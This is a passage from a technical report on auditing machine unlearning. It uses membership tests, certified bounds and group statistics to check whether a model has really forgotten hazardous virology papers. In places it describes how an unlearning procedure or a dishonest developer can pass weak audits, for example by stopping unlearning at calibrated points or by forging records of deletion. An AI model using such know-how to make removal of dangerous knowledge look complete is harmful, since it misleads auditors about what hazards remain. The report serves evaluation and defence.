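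With further training on the retained data, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or more for the private information and the misleading answers through all ten epochs of unlearning. The population test was much less accurate and would again have made the unlearning look successful.

On the random strings, by contrast, U-LiRA's accuracy dropped sharply after two epochs of unlearning, when the losses of unlearned models overlapped with those of models that had never seen the strings. With further unlearning, the unlearned models' losses rose beyond this overlap, and accuracy returned to its level before unlearning. A developer who stopped after two epochs would have done fairly well on the random strings, but the other two groups had no equally good stopping point within ten epochs.

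The researchers then tried to design an unlearning procedure that would defeat U-LiRA. They calculated in advance the average log probability that models trained without the random strings gave to each one, and stopped unlearning a string once its log probability fell below that average. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. Unlearning the remaining strings kept lowering the probability of the ones they had stopped unlearning, probably because the model was learning to give a low probability to any random string. A procedure that stops separately for each virology paper could have the same problem, since the papers have much more in common than random strings do.

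Two features of this experiment may have inflated U-LiRA's accuracy. The out-models had trained on none of the 300 examples, whereas the unlearned models had trained on all 300 and unlearned only 100. A proper retrained model would have trained on the other 200, so some of the measured difference may come from those examples. The out-models had also never been through unlearning, so the test could have detected general side effects of unlearning. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, by contrast, the models that had not trained on a given image had unlearned other images.

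### Benchmark scores that use one threshold

Benchmarks for unlearning in language models usually include a population test, because per-example tests cost so much. One example is the privacy-leakage score from the MUSE benchmark. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, use it in this form:

leakage = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

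Each AUC measures how well a simple score, such as the loss, separates the forget set from unseen texts. Positive leakage means the model has not fully forgotten the forget set, and negative leakage means unlearning went too far. Dividing by the retrained model's AUC accounts for differences in difficulty between the forget set and the unseen texts. If the retrained model has an AUC of 0.50 and the unlearned model 0.56, the leakage is (0.56 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.12.

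The score needs only one retrained model and no reference models. But a procedure can fail on every paper and still score zero, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the loss on half of the 500 virology papers stays lower than on any unseen paper, and the loss on the other half rises higher than on any unseen paper. The AUC is then 0.50. If the retrained model's AUC is also 0.50, the leakage is zero, even though a tester could identify all 500 papers.

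### Text that is harder to forget

Choosing the forget set at random, as is usual, can also make unlearning look better than it is. Wei and colleagues studied this with Enron emails that contain telephone numbers. The Houston area code, 713, appears 135,307 times in the collection and 484 appears once, so a random forget set will contain very few rare codes.

They compared three kinds of forget set. The first was a random selection of emails. The second was the same emails with each area code replaced by the rarest one, so any difference between the two sets' results had to come from the code. The third was real emails with rare codes. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 emails for five passes, then unlearned 1% of them, using a similar amount of compute for each method. The table shows the loss-based leakage score for some of the methods.

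| Unlearning method | Random emails | Same emails, rare code | Real emails with rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| Langevin unlearning (adds noise during training) | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 |
| Gradient ascent (raises the loss on the forget set) | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| EU-k (retrains only the last layers) | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 |

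Wei and colleagues conclude that the standard evaluation understates leakage for rare data by at least 20% in most cases. The first row suggests that much of the gap comes from stronger memorisation and existed before unlearning. Unlearning sometimes widened the gap in relative terms. EU-k removed 86% of the leakage for random emails but only 64% for real emails with rare codes. Gradient ascent reduced leakage more for the real emails with rare codes than for the random ones.

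The pattern was less regular on Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers fine-tuned on 50,000 emails. Gradient ascent went much too far, with scores of −0.562 for random emails, −0.430 for the altered ones and −0.464 for the real ones with rare codes, so the random emails were the furthest from the retrained model. The researchers recommend reporting the worst of the three results, which would cover both patterns.

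A similar difference could go unnoticed in a list of virology papers. If 450 of the 500 papers are about influenza and 50 are about a virus that few people study, a random sample of 20 would include only about two of the rarer papers, so an auditor should test those 50 separately.

In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) go further and plant texts that should be especially easy to detect. They point out that a model may predict an unseen text so well that nobody can tell it from a training text, even before unlearning. A low detection rate after unlearning is then weak evidence that the procedure worked. Their test, U-LiRA+, adds deliberately mislabelled texts to the training data, because a model should be unlikely to predict the wrong label for a text unless it trained on that text. The test then unlearns half of the audited texts and applies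 U-LiRA to the resulting model.

The researchers mislabel a set of audit texts and put a random half of them into the target model's training data. After training, they make the model unlearn that half. For each audit text, they also train some reference models that learn and then unlearn it, and others that never train on it. They then measure how many of the unlearned texts the test can distinguish from the mislabelled texts left out of the target model's training.

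Du and colleagues fine-tuned two language models of about 1.4 billion parameters to classify online comments by the writer's age or income. The comments were invented so that the original models could not have already trained on them. In one setting, U-LiRA on ordinary texts found 21.0% of members before unlearning and 1.6% after gradient ascent, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. U-LiRA+ still found 17.2% after gradient ascent. They also report that over 70% of unlearned texts remained detectable at an error rate below 0.1%, so results evidently vary a lot between settings. Retraining removed the traces, as expected.

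The number of audited texts limits how reliably a false positive rate as low as 0.1% can be measured. At an unlearning ratio of 1%, the researchers list 64 audited texts for the age dataset. Even if all 64 were unseen and produced no false positives, they would support only a claim that the rate is below about 5%, so the 0.1% figure depends on pooling results from many models.

U-LiRA+ can show that an unlearning procedure fails on mislabelled comments, which the model had to memorise. The same procedure would not necessarily fail on the H5N1 virology paper, because the model might have predicted much of that paper without training on it.

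### Leakage and fidelity to retraining

The experiments on CIFAR-10 and PaLM 2 used different out-models and so measured somewhat different things. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, separate the two measurements in a framework called RULI. Each has its own test:

| Measurement | Question for the test | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
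| Privacy leakage | Has this model unlearned the example, or did it never train on it? | Anyone with the final model and suitable reference models |
| Efficacy | Does this output come from an unlearned model or from a retrained one? | An honest developer, or someone with the developer's help |

An unlearning procedure can pass the privacy leakage test and fail the efficacy test. Suppose it leaves the loss on every virology paper 0.20 higher than in a retrained model, including papers that the developer never used. The 500 forgotten papers then look just like unseen virology papers, so there is no privacy leakage. But the mean loss on the H5N1 paper would be 2.90 in a retrained model and is 3.10 in the unlearned model, so the efficacy test would easily tell the two models apart. A developer who wants to suppress virology may be happy with this, but the unlearned model does not behave as if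 it had never trained on the papers.

RULI also targets vulnerable examples instead of random ones. When models had unlearned by raising the loss on the forget set, Naderloui and colleagues identified at least 20% of unlearned images on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at a false positive rate of 1%. For targeted seven-token sequences from WikiText-103, they identified up to 54%. They report that U-LiRA underestimated the leakage because it tested random examples, and that most heuristic methods did not come close to matching retraining.

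The 54% result comes from short sequences chosen because they were vulnerable. If only one table in a virology paper is dangerous, an auditor might do better to test the table in short pieces than to average the loss over the whole paper. The auditor would have to choose the pieces before looking at the target's scores, because otherwise the most suspicious piece could easily stand out only by chance.

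### When the earlier version is available

An auditor of an open-weight model may have a copy from before the unlearning as well as the new version. Having both makes the test much easier, although the game above excludes this. Du and colleagues propose flagging a text when its scores in the two versions differ greatly, since unlearning should affect forgotten texts more than unseen ones.

One experiment applied this test to a fine-tuned Pythia model with 64 audited texts, counting how many unlearned texts a tester could identify while making only one mistake. When the developer had properly retrained the model, a tester scoring texts by cross-entropy loss identified 27.6 on average. With gradient ascent, the average was 18.2, using the scoring rule that worked best for that method. So even a developer who does everything right can reveal which texts it removed, through the difference between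 the two versions of the model. This is a privacy failure, but for hazardous data it could be useful evidence that the developer removed the papers it listed.

Someone with both sets of weights may also be able to reconstruct the unlearned text. Du and colleagues attempted this by searching for a text whose removal, under the developer's unlearning method, would change the weights in the same direction as the observed change. With one of 1,000 training comments unlearned by gradient ascent, they recovered over 80% of the words on Pythia and about 40% on OPT.

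These comments were short, and the method requires knowing which unlearning procedure the developer used. An 8,000-token paper, unlearned along with 499 others, would surely be much harder to reconstruct. Even so, a developer who has unlearned hazardous papers should think carefully before publishing the weights of both versions of the model.

### What the test would cost for a large language model

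U-LiRA needs unlearning runs in addition to everything LiRA needs. Testing one paper with 64 unlearned and 64 retrained reference models would take 128 training runs from scratch and 64 unlearning runs. If each training run cost $100 million, the training alone would cost $12.8 billion.

As with LiRA, the auditor can use the same models to test many papers. The auditor could assemble 1,000 papers, train each of 128 models on a random 500 of them and then unlearn those 500. Each paper would have about 64 models that had unlearned it and 64 that had never seen it. This design keeps the forget set at 500 papers, the same size as the developer's, because size affects how well many unlearning methods work. The design measures only privacy leakage, since every model has been through unlearning. Measuring fidelity to retraining would require models that had not been through unlearning.

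The unlearning runs can also require a lot of computation. Kurmanji and colleagues found that SCRUB ran 7.4 times as fast as retraining when removing 100 CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet. At that rate, 10,240 unlearning runs would take as much computing time as about 1,380 training runs, more than five times the 256 needed to produce the original models.

The auditor would have to know the unlearning procedure in detail, including its learning rate and stopping rule. In the PaLM 2 experiment, a few more epochs turned a fairly successful removal of random strings into an obvious failure. Reference models that stopped one or two epochs earlier than the developer's could give bell curves in quite the wrong place.

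LiRA's offline version would avoid the need to train in-models, but it flags only unusually low losses, and unlearning can leave the loss on a paper either too low or too high. The test would therefore have to check both sides. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this moves the threshold from 3.09 to 3.29 standard deviations, which slightly reduces the test's power. More seriously, the offline test would miss an unlearned paper whose loss is close to the right mean but varies too little.

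Another variant, A-LiRA, uses augmented inputs to reduce the need for reference models. For a virology paper, these inputs would presumably be reworded copies, which may be more or less predictable than the original for reasons unrelated to training. Unlearning the paper may also raise the loss on the reworded copies. The original would then not stand out from them, and the test could miss the remaining trace of the paper.

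### Fine-tuning the documents in first

The most practical way to reduce the training required is to start from an existing model instead of training one from scratch. The auditor fine-tunes some copies on the papers plus other text, and the rest on the other text alone, then applies unlearning to the first group to remove the papers and compares the two groups. Hayes and colleagues did this with PaLM 2. As described, their design needs only 40 fine-tuned models and 120 unlearned ones. They report a total of 2,400, but they reached it partly by multiplying the 20 models trained with the added examples by the 20 trained without them.

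Fine-tuning replaces the part of the test that needs the most compute, but the unlearning runs still use the developer's actual procedure. The result is therefore evidence about how well that procedure removes recently learned documents. It is weaker evidence about papers in the model's pretraining data.

First, fine-tuning leaves a stronger and fresher trace than pretraining. PaLM 2 trained on the examples 15 times at the very end of training, whereas a virology paper may appear once among trillions of tokens, long before training ends. An unlearning procedure that fails on fine-tuned text might still work on the paper, because there is less to remove. It might also do worse, if the model has combined what it learned from the paper with what it learned from hundreds of related ones.

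The starting model may also have trained on the papers already. The out-models would then have seen the H5N1 paper once, and the test would compare them with models that saw it many times and then unlearned it. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented comments. An auditor would have to use unpublished papers, or start from a model whose developer had reliably filtered out the published ones.

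If the auditor applies these reference models to a target that somebody else pretrained, the bell curves will probably be too narrow. The reference models all share one pretraining run, so their losses differ only because of fine-tuning. Suppose their standard deviation on the H5N1 paper is 0.02, while separate pretraining runs would give 0.05. A threshold set for a 0.1% false positive rate would be 0.062 from the mean, and the actual rate would be about 11%, even if the mean were correct. The problem does not arise when the target and the reference models come from the same starting model, as they did in the PaLM 2 experiment.

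A cooperative developer could avoid both the reference models and the fine-tuning by planning the test before pretraining. It would randomly divide a large pool of harmless virology papers into three groups, train on two, and later unlearn one of those two together with the hazardous papers. The auditor would then compare the unlearned group with the group the model never saw. As with random withholding for an ordinary membership test, the measured false positive rate would be valid on average for that pool and model. The retained group, which the model trained on but did not unlearn, would show whether the test could detect these papers before unlearning. If the test can't tell retained papers from unseen ones, its failure to detect the unlearned papers is no evidence that the unlearning worked.

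## What a negative result can and cannot bound

Suppose the auditor tests the H5N1 paper and gets no flag. With an AUC of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the bell-curve conversion gives the test a power of about 0.9%. It therefore fails to flag 99.1% of members and 99.9% of non-members. If the auditor thought membership as likely as not beforehand, the probability of membership after the negative result is

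0.991 / (0.991 + 0.999) = 49.8%

For any prior probability π, the formula is

P(member | no flag) = π(1 − TPR) / [ π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)(1 − FPR) ]

The table applies it to tests of different power, keeping the prior at 50% and the false positive rate at 0.1%.

| Power | Probability of membership after no flag |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 49.8% |
| 10% | 47.4% |
| 50% | 33.4% |
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 94.7% | 5.0% |
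| 99% | 1.0% |

Reducing the probability to 5% requires a power of nearly 95%. At this false positive rate, the power was 7.3% on the 302-million-parameter language model of Hayes and colleagues, which would leave the probability at 48.1%.

An auditor who only wants to clear papers could use a looser threshold, since false positives matter less for that purpose, but the benefit is limited. With an AUC of 0.70, a threshold loose enough to flag 90% of non-members would still miss about 2% of members, and an unflagged paper would have an 18% chance of being a member.

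The likelihood ratio is more informative than the absence of a flag. In the worked example, where the in-models and out-models were 1.2 standard deviations apart, a loss of about 2.99 on the H5N1 paper would lower the probability that the model was trained on it from 50% to 5%. But only about 3% of models never trained on the paper would have a loss that high, so an honest developer would rarely get evidence this strong.

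An auditor who already trusts the developer's records may start with a 5% prior probability of membership. A negative result from the test with 0.9% power lowers that only to 4.96%. Reporting that the paper "passed a membership test" would then be misleading, because nearly all of the auditor's confidence that it was not in the training data comes from the records.

A negative result from a pooled test can be stronger evidence, but only against the alternative for which the auditor calculated the power. It may nearly rule out that the developer used all 500 papers, yet provide little evidence about whether a filter missed ten of them.

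### Lower bounds from tests, upper bounds from proofs

For unlearning, the auditor's question is how far the unlearned model is from a retrained one. Certified unlearning expresses this distance with two numbers, ε and δ. A procedure is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set S of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same holds with the two kinds of model swapped. The probabilities are over the randomness of training and unlearning. When both numbers are zero, the two distributions are identical.

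Any test for telling unlearned models from retrained ones picks out such a set, namely the models that it calls unlearned. Its true positive rate is the share of unlearned models in the set, and its false positive rate is the share of retrained models in it. Putting these into the definition with δ = 0 gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR, and so ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR)

Suppose a test recognises 5% of unlearned models at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If δ = 0, then ε is at least ln(50), or about 3.9, and any proof of a smaller ε for this procedure must be wrong. With δ = 0.01, the bound would be ln(0.04/0.001), or about 3.7.

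The inequality gives only a lower bound on ε. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a weaker test with a power of 0.2% would give a bound of 0.7, and guessing would give 0, although the procedure has not changed. To get an upper bound from tests, the auditor would have to try every possible test, including those that nobody has invented. A proof that ε is at most 0.5 with δ = 0 covers all of them, so no test with a false positive rate of 0.1% could have a power above about 0.16%.

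The lower bound also has to allow for sampling error. If the 5% true positive rate and 0.1% false positive rate came from 50 of 1,000 unlearned models and 1 of 1,000 retrained ones, exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence limits put the true positive rate at 3.7% or more and the false positive rate at 0.56% or less. The auditor can then claim, with 95% confidence, only that ε is at least 1.9. With five models of each kind, even a test that makes no errors gives a lower bound of zero, because the true positive rate could be as low as 48% and the false positive rate as high as 52%.

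Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training on different datasets can produce the same model, which is another reason why inspecting a finished model can't supply the upper bound. A developer could leave the weights untouched and claim that training without the papers could have produced the same weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim a developer can usefully submit to an audit is that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny.

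A certificate of this kind describes only the procedure. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) objects that guarantees based on the randomness of training give an inspector no evidence that an individual record was deleted. An auditor who accepts the proof must still establish that the developer ran the procedure on the listed papers with the settings the proof requires.

### Audits of certified and heuristic methods

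The most direct attempt to measure these lower bounds is that of Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. Their audit repeats the following steps:

1. Divide a pool of candidate examples into batches, and choose half of the batches at random.
2. Train a model on the chosen half together with the retain set, then unlearn the chosen half.
3. Guess from the unlearned model which batches it had trained on, using bell curves fitted in the manner of LiRA to the scores from 50 or so calibration runs.
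4. Convert the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε that holds with 95% confidence.

An auditor who guesses about many batches in each run can get large bounds from few runs, because they are very unlikely to get thousands of guesses right by luck. The auditor needs much more access than an outsider has, including the initial weights, the order of the training data and the ability to run the developer's procedures repeatedly.

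The table gives the bounds for a CIFAR-100 image classifier with a randomly chosen forget set, and for a small network that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays.

| Method | Formal guarantee | CIFAR-100 | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update | Only for convex losses | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | None | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | None | 79.5 | 0.17 |
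| Model clipping | Yes | About 0 | – |

Another certified method, rewind-to-delete, also had very small bounds. The Shakespeare result for gradient ascent shows that a small bound guarantees little, because someone who had run only that experiment might have passed a method that did very badly on photographs.

The large bounds also need careful interpretation because they apply to the whole forget set, which contained about 2,250 images in each CIFAR-100 run. Spread evenly, a bound of 142.5 would be only about 0.06 per image, so it does not mean that an auditor could identify any particular image with near certainty.

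The contrast between certified and heuristic methods is less stark than it looks, because the two were audited differently. For the heuristic methods, the auditor made 3,000 guesses about single images in each run. For the certified methods, where such guesses would have been no better than chance, the candidates were six batches of 750 images. With six batches and the 100 runs used for model clipping, the formula of Sarmasarkar and colleagues gives a bound of at most about 3.2, even if every guess is correct. The result of about 0 is still good evidence that the auditor could not tell the batches apart, but this audit could not have returned a bound in the tens.

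Some of the certificates were also too loose to be useful. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested model clipping with certified values of ε up to 100,000, and the largest would permit a likelihood ratio of e^100,000, which rules out nothing in practice. The audit still returned a lower bound of about 0, so the true ε could be anywhere between 0 and the certified value. The gap was much smaller on a simple convex problem, where the audit gave a lower bound of 2.5 against a certified ε of 10.

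*Auditing Machine Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods based on the Hessian, or on the related Fisher information matrix, fail to unlearn the requested data even when formally certified. This seems at first to contradict the good results for certified methods. The audit covers ten unlearning methods on six datasets and needs neither retrained models nor large numbers of reference models.

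The two audits' results agree for Hessian-based methods. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. Hessian-based methods use this curvature to estimate what the weights would have been without the forget set. The guarantee for the version that Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested assumes a convex loss, shaped like a single bowl, so it does not apply to neural networks, whose loss is not convex. A bad result on a neural network therefore does not show that the proof was wrong.

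Other work suggests that this mismatch is common. *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?* finds that Newton unlearning, which uses the Hessian in this way, performs worse in trained networks, including language models, because their Hessians are degenerate. The loss is almost flat in some directions, and dividing by near-zero curvature can produce a very large update. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, in *Gaussian certified unlearning in high dimensions*, add that two standard assumptions behind certificates, strong convexity and smoothness, rarely both hold when a model has about as many parameters as training examples.

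Ye and colleagues call fine-tuning on the retain set effective, but Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit gave it a bound of 81.5. The two audits test different claims. Ye and colleagues judge whether a method removed the target data, while Sarmasarkar and colleagues measure how easily an unlearned model can be told from a retrained one. Slight traces of thousands of images could add up to a large ε without causing a failure on any one image. A developer who says only that its method "passed an audit" may mean either claim, and only the one about ε can be compared with a certificate.

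### Unlearned papers that resemble neither group

Many audits of unlearning use a test trained to separate members from non-members, and treat every unlearned example on the non-member side as forgotten. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *SMI* that this inference is invalid. Many unlearning methods work against what the model learned from the forget set, so an unlearned example may resemble neither group, as the H5N1 paper did when unlearning raised its loss too far.

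Their formal argument extends a standard bound on a classifier's error. When the audited examples come from a different distribution than the classifier's training examples, the bound gains an extra term that grows with the difference. This weakens the usual guarantee, but it does not show that the error is large, or that it always favours the developer, as Sun and colleagues suggest.

Experiments with invented facts support the concern. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) selected unlearned models that matched a retrained one on the questions used in training, so an audit limited to those questions would have passed them. On held-out facts from the forget set, these models still differed from the never-learned level by 2.82 nats, a factor of about 17 in probability.

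Sun and colleagues propose to replace the yes-or-no test with an estimate of how far the forget set has moved. They extract the network's internal features for known members, known non-members and unlearned examples, and assume that

features of unlearned examples ≈ (1 − ρ) × features of members + ρ × features of non-members

where the symbols stand for distributions and ρ is between 0 and 1. They choose the ρ that fits best, either by matching the spread of the features or with a more flexible kernel method, and report it as the degree of forgetting. This needs no reference models, so it costs very little.

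The assumption is hard to reconcile with their own argument, because a mixture of two groups cannot describe examples that resemble neither. Suppose the only feature is the loss, with the same spread in each group and the earlier means of 2.84 for members, 2.90 for non-members and 3.00 after unlearning. No mixture of members and non-members has a mean of 3.00. Matching the means as closely as possible gives ρ = 1, or complete forgetting, even though an auditor could recognise the papers as unlearned from their high loss. Matching the spreads gives no answer, since ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 fit equally well. Real features have many dimensions and would seldom produce an exact tie, but a poor fit can still yield a high ρ.

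The method also reports a range, found by resampling the forget set and repeating the estimate. A narrow range shows that the estimate does not depend on a few unusual papers. The range doesn't account for a wrong mixture assumption or variation between training runs, so it can be narrow even when the estimate is wrong. An auditor could use ρ to compare unlearning methods during development, but should not treat ρ = 1 as certifying that unlearning succeeded.

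### Testing the forget set as a group

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, test whether a whole subset shows signs of training, rather than testing individual examples. They reason that examples which jointly shaped a model's weights leave a shared component in its outputs, so the outputs on one part of the subset are statistically related to the outputs on the rest.

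The auditor splits the subset at random into two halves and measures the dependence between the model's activations on each half, using a kernel statistic called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. Shuffling one half 200 times gives a distribution of values. The auditor repeats this for a set of examples known to be in the training data and a set known not to be, and decides that the model has unlearned the subset if the subset's distribution is closer to that of the unseen set than to that of the training set.

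To check the method, Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers without 5% of the data and tried to distinguish subsets of the omitted images from subsets of the training images. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate. If there were equal numbers of each kind of subset, labelling them all "in training" would score 0.67 under the usual definition of F1.

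| Images and network | 400 images | 1,000 images | 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, AllCNN | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A list of 500 virology papers is near the small end of this range, where the result depends heavily on the network. The reference sets would also have to consist of papers similar to those on the list. Zhang and colleagues drew their subsets at random from one collection, but the model's activations on 500 influenza papers may be similar just because the papers are similar.

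The method needs no retraining, which makes it attractive to an auditor of an open-weight model. But it gives one result for the whole group, with no false positive rate. If the developer unlearned 490 papers in the forget set and overlooked ten, the set would probably look unlearned. Like the other tests, the method can't put an upper limit on what remains.

### Why certificates for single papers do not add up

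A developer might offer a separate certificate for each of the 500 papers. Even if every certificate is valid, together they give a much weaker guarantee for the whole list. Suppose that removing any one paper changes the distribution of models by at most ε = 0.1, with δ = 0. Going from a model that used all 500 papers to one that used none takes 500 such steps, and the ε values add, so the guarantee for the list is only ε = 50. After 70 papers the total is already 7, high enough to allow a test with perfect power at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

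This is a worst case, and the true difference may be far smaller. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) includes an experiment on whether the worst case can actually happen. The paper's certificates cover deletion requests that arrive one after another. Each compares the released model with the model that the same process would have produced if the current group of records had never been in the training data, with the earlier deletions unchanged. No certificate compares the released model with one that never saw any of the deleted records.

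One experiment used a simple classifier of handwritten digits, trained on data from 200 writers, to compare removing one writer's records in a single request with removing them in several. The target was an artificial writer designed to be easy to detect, with 16 copies of one wrongly labelled image. The experiment included 1,024 runs of the whole process with this writer and 1,024 without, and measured how well an attacker who knew all the other records could tell the two cases apart. The measure is d, the same separation between two bell curves, in standard deviations, that links AUC to power.

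| Requests used to delete the writer | Certified limit on d for each request | Measured d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

With eight requests, every deletion was certified, but the writer as a whole was three times as detectable as the certified limit. The attack's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.74. Under the bell-curve model, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, power is 0.26% when d is 0.30 and 1.5% when d is 0.91. For a real writer, d stayed between −0.02 and 0.14 however the requests were divided, so the failure may be rare with ordinary data.

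Benarroch and colleagues trace the problem to requests that depend on one another. Their certificates assume that the other deletions would have happened anyway, which is false when one decision triggers them all. A developer who removes 500 papers under a single policy on dangerous pathogens should therefore treat the list as one group. In Benarroch and colleagues' method, the limit on the standard deviation of the added noise grows in proportion to group size, so a certificate for 500 papers could need 500 times as much noise as a certificate for one. Their proof also requires a strongly convex loss, so it does not apply to language models.

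### What an audit reveals about other data

A stronger test would make a negative result more informative, but the auditor would also learn more about the retain set, the data that nobody asked to delete. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) studies a developer who may secretly carry out only a fraction η of the unlearning update, and an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about the retain set. The auditor can query the model and see noisy output probabilities, but cannot see the weights.

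For models with a convex loss, they prove that the auditor cannot reliably catch the developer without also learning something about who is in the retain set. In a large training set, with a fixed number of queries,

β ≥ min(κ, 1) × (1 − α − α′)

approximately. Here α is the chance of passing a developer who cut corners, α′ is the chance of failing an honest one, and β is the auditor's advantage over guessing about the membership of one retained record. The factor κ depends mainly on how closely that record's effect on the model is aligned with the effect of the forget set. If κ is 0.2 and the auditor makes each mistake 5% of the time, β is at least 0.18, which amounts to guessing membership correctly 59% of the time instead of 50%.

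This is because both questions depend on small shifts in the same weights. A query that is highly sensitive to what remains of the forget set is also sensitive to any retained record that moved the weights in a similar direction. An auditor could design queries that avoid this only if they knew the retained records in advance. The factor κ also grows as η approaches 1. A developer who has done most of the unlearning leaves a fainter signal, and the queries needed to detect it reveal more.

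Most retained records are at little risk. In experiments with logistic regression on artificial data, Tang and colleagues found that most were barely aligned with the forget set, but a few were strongly aligned. The leak also shrank as the forget set grew, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of its size. They saw a similar trade-off in neural networks trained on shopping records and CIFAR-10, but the theorem does not cover those models.

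For a list of virology papers, the exposed records would probably be other documents on the same subject. These might include a hazardous paper that the developer overlooked, which the auditor would want to find. They might equally include unpublished research or patients' records, which the developer has good reason to protect.

The theorem applies only to audits that rely on querying the model. Tang and colleagues describe another approach, where the developer uses secure hardware or a cryptographic proof to show that it ran the unlearning procedure. A certificate needs that evidence, and this approach could provide it. However, they also cite work in which a dishonest developer forged a record of unlearning by choosing retained examples that imitated the effect of the deleted ones.

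## Why a missing membership signal does not show missing knowledge

A perfect membership test would flag every member and no non-members, so a negative result on the H5N1 paper would prove that the developer had not trained on it. A negative result from a real test shows much less, but even with a perfect test, the auditor wouldn't know whether the model could list the mutations.

The reason lies in what the test compares. Carlini and colleagues define their two distributions by whether the models trained on one particular example, and say nothing about what else those models learned. The argument has four steps:

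1. A perfect negative result shows that the target is an out-model for the paper.
2. Out-models train on the rest of the developer's data.
3. If other documents in that data contain the same facts, out-models can learn the facts from them.
4. The target can therefore know the facts, and the test result is no evidence that it doesn't.

Only the third step depends on the particular corpus. If the H5N1 paper were the only source of its findings, and nobody could work them out from other sources, a perfect negative would be good evidence that the model didn't know them. Neither condition is likely to hold for most published science.

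### One paper out of twenty

Suppose twenty papers describe the same laboratory protocol, and the developer removes one of them before training. If each paper has an independent 20% chance of teaching the model the protocol, the chance that a model trained on n of them knows it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Papers left in the training data | Chance that the model knows the protocol |
|---|---|
| 20 | 98.8% |
| 19 | 98.6% |
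| 10 | 89.3% |
| 3 | 48.8% |
| 1 | 20.0% |
| 0 | 0% |

A perfect test on the removed paper returns a negative, but removing it lowers the chance that the model knows the protocol by only about 0.3 percentage points. The developer would have to remove 17 of the 20 papers to bring that chance below one half. Real models don't learn by this formula, but the conclusion holds as long as the twentieth paper adds little to what a model learns from the other nineteen.

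Measuring the papers one at a time would also mislead an auditor about where the knowledge came from. The model learned the protocol entirely from these twenty papers, but removing any one of them makes almost no difference, so the auditor might conclude that none of them mattered.

When a protocol is repeated across many documents, a model is more likely to learn it, but the out-models' scores also move closer to the in-models' scores. The model is therefore most likely to know the protocol when the test has the least to detect. The test may still detect a paper from its distinctive wording, but detecting an odd sentence in the acknowledgements does not show whether the model knows the protocol.

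If the tests were perfect, negative results on all twenty papers would show that the model had not learned the protocol from any of them. It could still have learned it from a thesis, a patent or a translated review that was missing from the auditor's list. Perfectly unlearning one paper has the same limit, because the resulting model matches one retrained without that paper but still trained on the other nineteen.

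### Removing data and preventing outputs

Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing training data and suppressing outputs, which leads to a similar conclusion. Suppressing outputs, for example with a filter, can leave the information in the weights. Even after training data is removed, the model can still be able to produce much the same output from what remains.

One example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but did include people's own photographs, such as snapshots from Disney World. When prompted for Mickey Mouse, the model still produced a recognisable likeness. A perfect membership test would have returned a negative for every one of Disney's own drawings.

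A model can also combine what it has learned with information from a user. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of many similar people. A user who supplies that person's address and demographic details might still get a correct guess about the person's health. The retrained model has no record of that person to leak, so a membership test would correctly detect none.

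These examples probably overstate how well a model could reconstruct a removed protocol. A cartoon mouse has a few well-known features, while a protocol may depend on exact quantities and conditions that nobody could guess from related work. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of training documents, which would make it easier to remove than a general tendency such as rudeness. So for hazardous papers, other documents that state the same facts are probably a bigger problem than inference from unrelated ones.

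Bogen and colleagues also discuss a flawed legal argument. A developer accused of copying an artist's work might retrain without it, show that the new model still produces similar pictures, and conclude that the work was not the cause. They call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because the training data may contain other copies of the work or pictures derived from it. The auditor who measured the twenty papers one at a time made the same mistake. Similarly, a developer who finds that removing the H5N1 paper changes nothing has not shown that the model lacks its findings.

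### Four combinations of signal and knowledge

A membership signal and the related knowledge can each be present or absent, and all four combinations occur.

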